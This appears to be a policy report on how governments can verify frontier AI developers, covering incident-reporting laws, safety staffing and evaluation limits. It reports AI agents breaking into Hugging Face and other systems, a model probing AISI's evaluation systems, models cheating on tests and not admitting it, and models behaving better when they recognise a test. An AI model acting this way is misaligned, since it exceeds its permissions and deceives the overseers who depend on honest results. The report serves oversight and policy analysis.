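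Other members of Congress had already asked for the records on August 10. Twenty-nine of them wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to demand the logs of the Hugging Face incident, and 22 wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about its three breaches, according to *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* in Becker's Hospital Review. The members gave both companies two weeks to respond.

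### What counts as a critical incident

An incident report describes something that has already happened, so a government can use it without relying on a test of the model. There is often a second record to compare it with. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack on its systems. An investigator could compare these with OpenAI's logs of the same agents. But developers have to report only the incidents that fit a legal definition, and the definitions differ a good deal.

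| Rule | Status | Main triggers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 1, 2027 | Broadly similar to SB 53 | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill | Any unauthorized access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
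| EU code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, respectively |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both give developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU code, developers must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

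If a foreign agency copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report the theft within 72 hours, and the EU code would require a report within five days. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it as a critical incident, because access to the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. This is a serious gap because the developer cannot take back stolen weights, and a government that learns of the theft only after someone dies has lost the chance to prepare.

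Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer or if the event amounted to harm from a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act includes "loss of control" without any minimum harm, which probably covers this case. But the bill does not define the phrase, so it could also cover an agent that deletes the wrong folder.

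The deception trigger is the hardest to apply. The FRONTIER Act sensibly excludes behavior in tests designed to elicit deception, since developers would otherwise have to report successful experiments. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. To judge whether a lie to a monitoring program made such an event more likely, the developer has to rely on its evaluations of what the model could do.

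Officials could avoid much of this with triggers that an engineer can recognize in a log, such as a copy of the weights in a location not on the inventory, or an agent using a system outside its permissions. These triggers would produce far more reports, many of them trivial. To limit the volume, officials could have developers log all such events, send a monthly summary, and report within 72 hours only those that involved weights or someone else's systems.

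### How long the news took

The Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case of 2026. Hardwareluxx reports that it began with an OpenAI evaluation on July 9, while OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face itself to July 11–13.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | The incident begins during an evaluation | 0 |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 2–4 |
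| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 7 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 11 |
| August 3 | A House committee asks OpenAI for a briefing | 25 |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 48 |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach four days before the developer worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the reporting period began on July 20, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23, the EU code's five-day deadline on July 25 and California's 15-day deadline on August 4. A report filed at the 72-hour deadline would have reached officials a week after the public learned of the breach, but it would still have been useful because it would have identified the likely culprit.

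This timeline doesn't include the date OpenAI first notified a government, so the delay before notification, which matters most to a regulator, can't be calculated. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents to the AI Office, but ECO's account of her remarks gives no dates.

Anthropic's incidents took longer to come to light. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* dates the earliest to April and the company's disclosure of all three to the end of July. At least three months therefore passed before the first breach was made public. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of more than 140,000 evaluation runs, apparently prompted by the Hugging Face case. If each incident was confined to a single run, an inspector who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding any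 of them.

Reporting deadlines that start at discovery do not limit how long a developer takes to discover an incident. A developer that never reviews its logs could fail to discover an incident and still meet every deadline. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to give the date of the incident but not the date the developer learned of it, although officials could add that requirement by regulation. They would need both dates to tell whether the developer was slow to discover the incident or slow to report it.

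Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists the Hugging Face case alongside another incident, in which OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. Calculating the reporting delay would require the dates on which OpenAI discovered the access and told Australian officials. The laws and the bill described above direct reports to authorities in California, New York, Washington or Brussels, but none clearly requires a developer to tell the government whose system its agents entered.

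### Keeping the reports safe

A full description of a developer's defenses would be very useful to a thief, and a government that collected one from every developer would hold them all in one place. The AI Office already has answers about security from about ten companies. A spy who obtained those files could compare the companies and target the one with the weakest defenses.

The security risk of a report depends on what it contains. The FRONTIER Act requires incident reports to give only the date, the reason the incident was critical, and whether it involved internal use of the model. This information is of little help to a thief if the weakness has already been fixed. Network diagrams and descriptions of unrepaired faults are far more sensitive, and officials rarely need their own copies.

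The FRONTIER Act would limit access to incident reports to staff with "a specific need to know", but it would also let state attorneys general sign up to receive them. If all 50 did, each report would be held in 51 offices and would be only as secure as the least secure of them. For the annual audits, a developer could make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The bill is inconsistent about the finished audit report. One clause has the developer send the Commerce Department a redacted version, while another requires it to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which would include the audit report.

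The simplest protection is for the government to collect less information. Officials can keep the number of copies, the number of accounts, the date of the last audit and the list of incidents in their own files, and leave the rest with the developer for inspectors to read there. To show that it has not altered the documents it holds before an inspection, the developer could file a cryptographic hash of each one with the government on the day it was written. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. A thief who stole the government's copy would get only this code, but an inspector could later recompute it from the developer's document to confirm that the document was the original.

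## Governance, staffing and internal use of AI

The documents a developer keeps for inspectors also describe the company itself, including who approves a training run, how many people work on safety, and how employees can report a problem. These records matter most for models that only the company's staff use, because no customers can notice if something goes wrong.

### Who can stop a run or a release

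A developer can name the officer responsible for its safety policy from its organization chart. This gives officials someone to call and to hold responsible for a false report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI law, would require every large developer to name such an officer. But a title is weak evidence of authority, because the officer may only write the policy while the chief executive decides what to release.

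Officials would learn more if the developer reported who can stop a training run, internal use or a release, and who can overrule that person. If the head of safety can block a release but the chief executive can immediately reverse the decision, the head of safety is in effect an adviser. The developer could also report each date on which someone used the power to stop one of these activities. A record of two decisions to block a release, one of them later reversed, would be much more informative than a record of none, because a head of safety who has blocked nothing in three years may have had no reason to or may not have dared.

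A company's charter and bylaws set out the board's powers, and the board's minutes record whether the directors use them. So an official might ask on what dates the board discussed a model's risks, and whether that was before or after release.

Changes to safety policies are the easiest of these facts to check, because anyone who saved the old version can compare it with the new one. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore loosen the framework, release a model the next day and publish the justification four weeks later. A government that wanted early warning would ask developers to report changes before they took effect.

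### Counting safety staff

Suppose the invented developer from the earlier sections has 3,000 employees. The table adds one group at a time to its "safety staff" to show how much the definition matters.

| Group | People | Running total | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who study how to keep models under control | 45 | 45 | 1.5% |
| Testers of dangerous capabilities | 25 | 70 | 2.3% |
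| Security engineers | 60 | 130 | 4.3% |
| Staff who deal with abusive users | 90 | 220 | 7.3% |
| Policy and legal staff | 40 | 260 | 8.7% |
| Product engineers who spend a tenth of their time on safety reviews | 200 | 460 | 15.3% |

The company could truthfully report 70 safety staff or 460. If it counted the product engineers by the time they spend on reviews, they would add only 20 full-time equivalents, for a total of 280.

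Sticking to one definition does not fully solve this. Suppose that over the next year the company hires 50 people to deal with abusive users and loses 20 of its 70 researchers and testers. Safety staff would rise from 460 to 490 by the broad definition but fall from 70 to 50 by the narrow one, and a government worried about loss of control would care about the second figure. Officials should ask for the number in each group and add them up themselves.

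SB 53 incidentally creates a second record of how many safety staff a company has. It protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires developers to notify them of their rights. One way to comply is to send each of them a written notice every year, which they must acknowledge. If a company advertised 460 safety staff but held only 70 signed notices, it would need to explain the difference.

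Departures also need to be broken down by team. Twenty resignations are less than 1% of a company of 3,000 but more than a quarter of a team of 70. Payroll records reliably show when people left, but not whether they left in protest or for another reason, such as better pay.

Compute assigned to safety is also hard to define, and its share depends on which total it is measured against. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. If its stock of chips later grew tenfold, the company could keep that promise with 2 percent of them. Job-scheduling software can show how many chip-hours went to jobs labeled "safety", but engineers choose the labels, and some work is hard to classify. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, for example, makes it both safer and a better product.

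### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. As with security, the law sets no minimum standard for what the developer promises, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising little.

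Most of the law's duties combine facts that an official can count with claims that depend on tests.

| Duty | What an official can count or compare | What depends on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publication date, topics covered, changes and the reasons for them | Whether the thresholds and safeguards are adequate |
| Report with each new model | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions, extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Results of the risk assessments |
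| Summary of risks from internal use | Whether it arrived, and when | The assessment behind it |
| Internal governance practices | Approval rules, records of decisions | Whether the decisions were right, if they relied on test results |
| Whistleblower channel | Notices, reports received, updates sent | Nothing, unless a report concerns a test |

The summaries of risks from internal use are the most unusual of these. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, the law accounts for the danger a model can pose even if only employees use it, and companies must address the risk that it will get around their internal oversight. Large developers send the confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that they choose.

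The state receives a summary of "any assessment" but no list of the models that staff are using. The company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party. An official who receives one summary in a quarter therefore can't tell whether the company was using one model internally or five. The company could list those models and the date staff began using each without doing any testing, and the official could then ask about any model that had no assessment.

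The law also doesn't ask for the name of a responsible officer, the number of safety staff or the compute they receive.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, although smaller ones also have to publish reports on new models. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

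### Who may blow the whistle

Employees are often the only people who can tell officials that a company's account of itself is wrong. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or certain colleagues. If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

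The definition of a covered employee leaves out most of the company. An engineer who notices during a training run that someone has switched off the monitoring may not qualify as "responsible" for such risks. California's general whistleblower law protects the engineer for reporting a violation, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Those amendments also removed contractors. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists contractors among the people the law protects, but the enacted text covers only employees.

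Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also objects that the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It points out that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful too. The exclusion could matter a good deal if the government becomes a major user of frontier models.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except that no report goes to anyone accused in it. A company can count the reports and measure how long each took to resolve. A low count is hard to interpret, since employees may have nothing to report or may not trust the channel. An official could learn more by asking how many reports led to a change and then reading a few of them.

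### SB 53's first year

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Several companies have published frameworks to comply with it and with similar state laws. Early that year, the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

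The public has few official numbers for judging the rest of the year. The office's first summary of incidents and the Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. The law does not require a similar publication about the internal-use summaries, so Californians may never learn how many were submitted.

The Hugging Face breach in July was the first big test of California's AI safety law. The state said the breach did not meet the threshold for an incident report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required safety measures before training began and yearly audits by outsiders.

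OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, Constantin (2026) reported on August 24 in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as wanting developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security. Both articles note that OpenAI had opposed the law. Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill would have been SB 1047. A monitoring duty would suit a regulator without good tests, because an inspector can check which runs were monitored.

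*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It calls the law a critical first step and says California should build up its capacity for evaluation. (One of the authors has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.) Verification looks limited so far. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) warned that the law provided no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

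### Reporting on automated AI research

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and improve the next model. If this speeds up development enough, a new capability could appear between official reviews. Human oversight may also shrink as the models do more of the work.

The blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released on August 10 would require developers to report how far they have automated their research. It covers companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in this automation. The group modeled these rules on the quarterly and event-driven reports that American companies file for investors.

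Each quarterly report would give the share of compute used for autonomous work in each of four categories, and the share of the resulting outputs that people reviewed. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the models had replaced, but only as supplements. This order of priority is sensible because schedulers record chip-hours directly, while someone has to estimate how long a person would have taken.

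The compute share can still mislead. Suppose the invented developer uses 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, divided as follows:

- 67 million on the pre-training run, which people designed and started
- 20 million on experiments that people designed
- 13 million on experiments that AI agents designed and started

The autonomous share is 13 percent in a quarter when a pre-training run makes up 67 percent of the total. If the next quarter has no pre-training run and everything else stays the same, the share becomes 13 out of 33, or 39 percent. Officials would see the figure triple although nobody had automated anything more. A separate category for large training runs would prevent this.

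Counting autonomous work also requires a rule for deciding who started it. Without one, a company could call a thousand of its agents' experiments human-led because an employee approved them all with one click.

A company's review rate can stay the same while its reviewers spend much less time on each change. Suppose agents produce 20,000 changes to the company's code each week and people check 10 percent of them. Ten reviewers working 35 hours each have about ten and a half minutes per change. If the agents' output grows fivefold and the same ten people still check 10 percent, they have about two minutes per change. To account for this, Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to report against a definition of "meaningful" oversight that includes whether the volume and speed of the work leave a supervisor able to assess it. The number of reviewers and the hours they spent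 would help an official judge that.

The four-day notice depends on what counts as "material", which the blueprint leaves mostly to later rules. The four days, like the incident deadlines, start at discovery, so a company that measures its automation only once a quarter will rarely trigger the notice. Penalties would apply to knowingly false statements and missing records, but not to a truthful disclosure alone. Without that protection, a company might prefer not to measure its automation.

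The idea was still under discussion on October 26, when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the group's framework for such disclosures. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

### The Institute for Progress's alternative

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants much of the same information but would collect it differently. Its list includes changes in the number of human research staff, how often people review or intervene in each type of task, how the company divides its compute, and the gap in capability between internal and public models. The first three come from records, but measuring the capability gap requires tests.

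One of its measures avoids the problem in the example above by comparing the compute used for AI-designed experiments with the compute used for human-designed ones. For the invented developer, the ratio is 13 to 20 in both quarters, with or without a pre-training run.

| | Americans for Responsible Innovation | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Data on research automation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Who sees it | Government, with public summaries in one category | Everyone, with exceptions for sensitive breakthroughs |
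| Compulsory disclosures | Also safety frameworks, incidents and test results | Risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave |
| Access inside companies | Standing teams of government examiners | Government experts placed with developers |

IFP argues that publication would let outside researchers study the trends, and that concerns about secrecy are manageable because the leading companies already know most of the technical information. It also wants to avoid creating a regulator that people could misuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies, in effect, that companies have an incentive to keep this evidence private.

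The second argument is stronger on early warning. A company can stop publishing a voluntary figure in the quarter when it becomes alarming, and IFP's own history of the industry gives little reason to trust voluntary disclosure. IFP says that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3 in 2020 and Google published detailed scaling research in 2022, but that disclosure has since become minimal. IFP is right, though, that secret figures get little scrutiny. An outside researcher might have spotted the problem with the 39 percent in an afternoon. A government could require companies to file the figures and then publish the definitions and industry-wide totals itself.

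Bills in Congress already address internal use. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of risks from internal use, much as SB 53 does. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Developers would have to judge a model's capability to know whether they must report it. The filings on compute and review would begin earlier and would not require that judgment.

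### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from under 1 percent in February.

The index is hard to compare with a compute share because it measures who directs the work. A model could lead a quarter of a company's projects while using 2 percent of its chips, or write nearly all of the code for projects that people lead. The index is more informative in principle, since a government would want to know when people stop directing the research. But it depends on a judgment about what counts as leading, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the company replaced the rating model partway through such a series, some of the increase could come from the new model giving higher ratings for the same work.

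An outside auditor could check the index without testing Claude's research ability. The auditor would draw 400 pieces of work at random from the company's records and have people rate them without seeing the model's ratings. If the raters also put the share at 26 percent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish 26 percent from 1 percent. Until someone does this, officials should treat the index as a self-estimate. It is still useful, because a reported rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is a good reason to ask for the records.

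Even an accurate index wouldn't show that AI progress had sped up. IFP notes that Anthropic's measurements suggested a faster trend after its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speedup as of August. Automation might be making up for problems that are getting harder.

### Securities filings

Investors already have a right to some of this information. A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus that describes its business, its main risks, its directors and senior executives, and how many people it employs. It must then file quarterly and annual reports, and disclose certain events within four business days. Material misstatements can lead to lawsuits and penalties, which makes a filing more credible than a blog post.

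The computing commitments and training delay discussed earlier come from Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026. There is no clear evidence that OpenAI has published a prospectus. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, also reviews draft prospectuses in private, so a company can be well advanced in the process before outsiders see anything.

The main limitation is that companies only have to disclose what matters to investors. A safety team of 70 could shrink by half without noticeably affecting the profits of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies must report the departure of directors and top executives within four business days, but they need not report the departure of a head of safety below that rank.

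*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes to fill some of the gaps by adding a dedicated item for AI incidents to companies' event reports and a standing section on AI strategy, governance and risk to their annual reports. These additions would follow the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which gives companies four business days to report an attack after deciding that it is material. The paper also proposes reversing changes from 2012 that let large private companies avoid public reporting. This reversal may be the most important proposal for getting information early, because a developer can train frontier models for years before selling shares to the public.

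Strauss and colleagues deliberately focus on effects that matter to a business rather than "abstract capabilities". The items they propose would therefore need little evaluation science, but they would miss a danger that had not yet cost the company anything. Reports may also become less frequent, because the Trump administration has pushed to end mandatory quarterly reporting.

### Form and conduct

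These facts describe a company on paper, which may not match how it works in practice. A developer can appoint a safety officer nobody listens to, and its board can hold powers it is unable to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. An official who had read the bylaws beforehand would have known who could dismiss the chief executive but would have overestimated the board's power in practice.

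The objection holds for charters, titles and policies, but much less for records of what people did, such as chip-hours, resignations, blocked releases and hours of review. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 showed that somebody there was able and willing to stop a large training run, which no organization chart could have shown. Each formal fact should therefore come with a record of its use. If a company reports that two people must approve internal use of a new model, an inspector can ask for the last ten approvals and how long each took. Ten approvals of eight seconds each would show that the approvers were not seriously reviewing the requests.

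Companies can also fake some of this evidence. A manager who knows that inspectors look at review times can tell reviewers to keep the review window open for five minutes. Faking is harder when inspectors can also talk to the reviewers, which is a good argument for permanent examination teams. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes such teams, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

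Its blueprint separates whether a developer follows its framework from whether the framework is good enough. Judging the framework requires evaluation science, but an examiner can often check compliance without it, for example by finding from the files that the company never ran a test its framework calls for. Under SB 53, a large developer that skips such a test can face a penalty, whatever the test would have shown.

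## Capability and risk results: why they depend on the developer's tests

Confirming that a company ran a test is easier than judging how much the test is worth, because the developer makes a series of choices between identifying a danger and reporting a conclusion about it. An honest company could make several of those choices differently and report the opposite conclusion.

Suppose the company behind the invented model from the earlier sections reports that the model is below "high" risk for helping an unskilled attacker take over a business's network. The table follows that claim from the beginning. (Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do.)

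| Step | In the company's report | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | An unskilled attacker takes over a network | Which harms to test for, and who the attacker is |
| Stand-in task | A simulated network with no security staff | How closely the simulation resembles a real network |
| Elicitation | Ten attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each | Tools, budget, number of attempts, safeguards on or off |
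| Scoring | Two takeovers, one of which exploited a bug in the simulation | Whether the one with the bug counts |
| Threshold | "High" starts at success in 20 percent of attempts | The figure, and when to set it |
| Conclusion | One success in ten, so the company releases the model | What a result on either side of the line leads to |

If the company had counted the takeover that used the bug, the model would have reached the threshold. With a larger budget, the model might have reached it even if that takeover was not counted.

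### Choosing the harm and the stand-in

The law partly determines which risks a developer tests for. According to Kodama and Chen, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only the code lists harmful manipulation. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 without testing how well its model manipulates people. The developer also decides whose abilities to compare, which can affect the result because a model that teaches a trained virologist nothing may still help a beginner.

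Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so testers use a stand-in. In biology, the cheap stand-in is a written exam, and the best models already beat experts on several such exams. Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that an exam doesn't measure hands-on skill or whether a beginner can get useful answers out of the model.

The largest public randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with this kind of laboratory work ran between June and August 2025. In it, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the process of rebuilding a virus. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. The trial found no significant effect: four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 percent).

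The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI help lowering a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. A developer could accurately describe the result as "no significant effect" or as "a 40 percent improvement".

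The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results. But so few people finished the workflow that the AI group would have needed more than twice as many successes as the other group to show a significant difference. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about later models.

Two tests of the same risk can rank models in opposite orders. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. It called Astra its most aligned model.

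The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a different result on September 28. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it trusts) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off, which may explain part of the difference. Probably neither test is wrong, since a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. But a government with only OpenAI's report would have seen a result of zero and been missing AISI's evidence of risk.

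### How hard the testers try

An AI agent works through a long task by writing tokens, and testers usually cap how many it can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how this cap affects the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

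Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts off the longest ones first, and those are usually the most worrying. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats it as a lower bound. On a set of health questions, though, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because it had no way to check its answers.

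The software around the model, known as a harness, can matter just as much. It passes the model each new piece of the task and controls what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the same model scored on the same games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, where Astra kept only the notes it chose to write, it scored 62.7 percent. In the other, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9 percent, for about $7,000 less. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness.

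ARC Prize considers the two harnesses to measure different things and now reports results from both. The Standard harness compares all models under identical conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Many readers have confused the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9 percent circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The site admitted that it had printed the comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent.

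OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. Changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

The complaint seems fair, but it came from OpenAI, which wants high scores on puzzle games, so its engineers had a good reason to search for whatever was holding the model back. In a test for dangerous abilities, however, a low score lets the company release its product with fewer restrictions, and nobody there has the same commercial reason to search. An official who receives a low score can't tell from the number whether anyone looked for the settings that would have raised it.

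### What counts as a success

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, ran into a scoring problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could score such attempts in three ways:

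| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out removed several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

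Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest of three figures puts the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far above both. METR considers none of the three robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluator therefore relied partly on the developer's own tests.

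Other evaluators have the same trouble. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat on some cyber tasks without being prompted to. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

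AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before they publish a capability result. Even then, they can say only that, to the best of their knowledge, no cheating has gone undetected. A developer's pass rate doesn't show whether anyone read the transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that these tests depend on many pieces of software, any of which can have bugs that a pass rate hides.

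A score can leave out much of what a model did during a test. In one AISI case, a table of results would have shown only a failed task. Staff had set up the task wrong by mistake, and no model could have solved it. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert.

### When the model recognizes the test

Results can also mislead because a model behaves differently when it appears to recognize a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this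 awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks nobody is testing it. The experiments can't measure how much, partly because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

METR saw substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

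On its own, this position would be awkward, because good and bad results would both be grounds for concern. METR addresses this by looking at how OpenAI works. It credited the company for monitoring internal use extensively, sharing incidents, and not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. An auditor can check all three in the company's records without running a test. METR believes that ordinary testing before release cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

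### Thresholds and what follows from them

Developers mostly write their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and its original edition found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds. These thresholds are usually descriptions rather than scores. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement, for instance, is a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Test results don't come in that form, so someone at OpenAI has to decide which scores meet the description.

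OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but that none had reached High in self-improvement. "Treating as" is a sensible phrase because a company can apply the stricter safeguards without claiming that its tests have proved the danger. Saying that a model has not reached a level needs much more support, because it removes a reason for caution.

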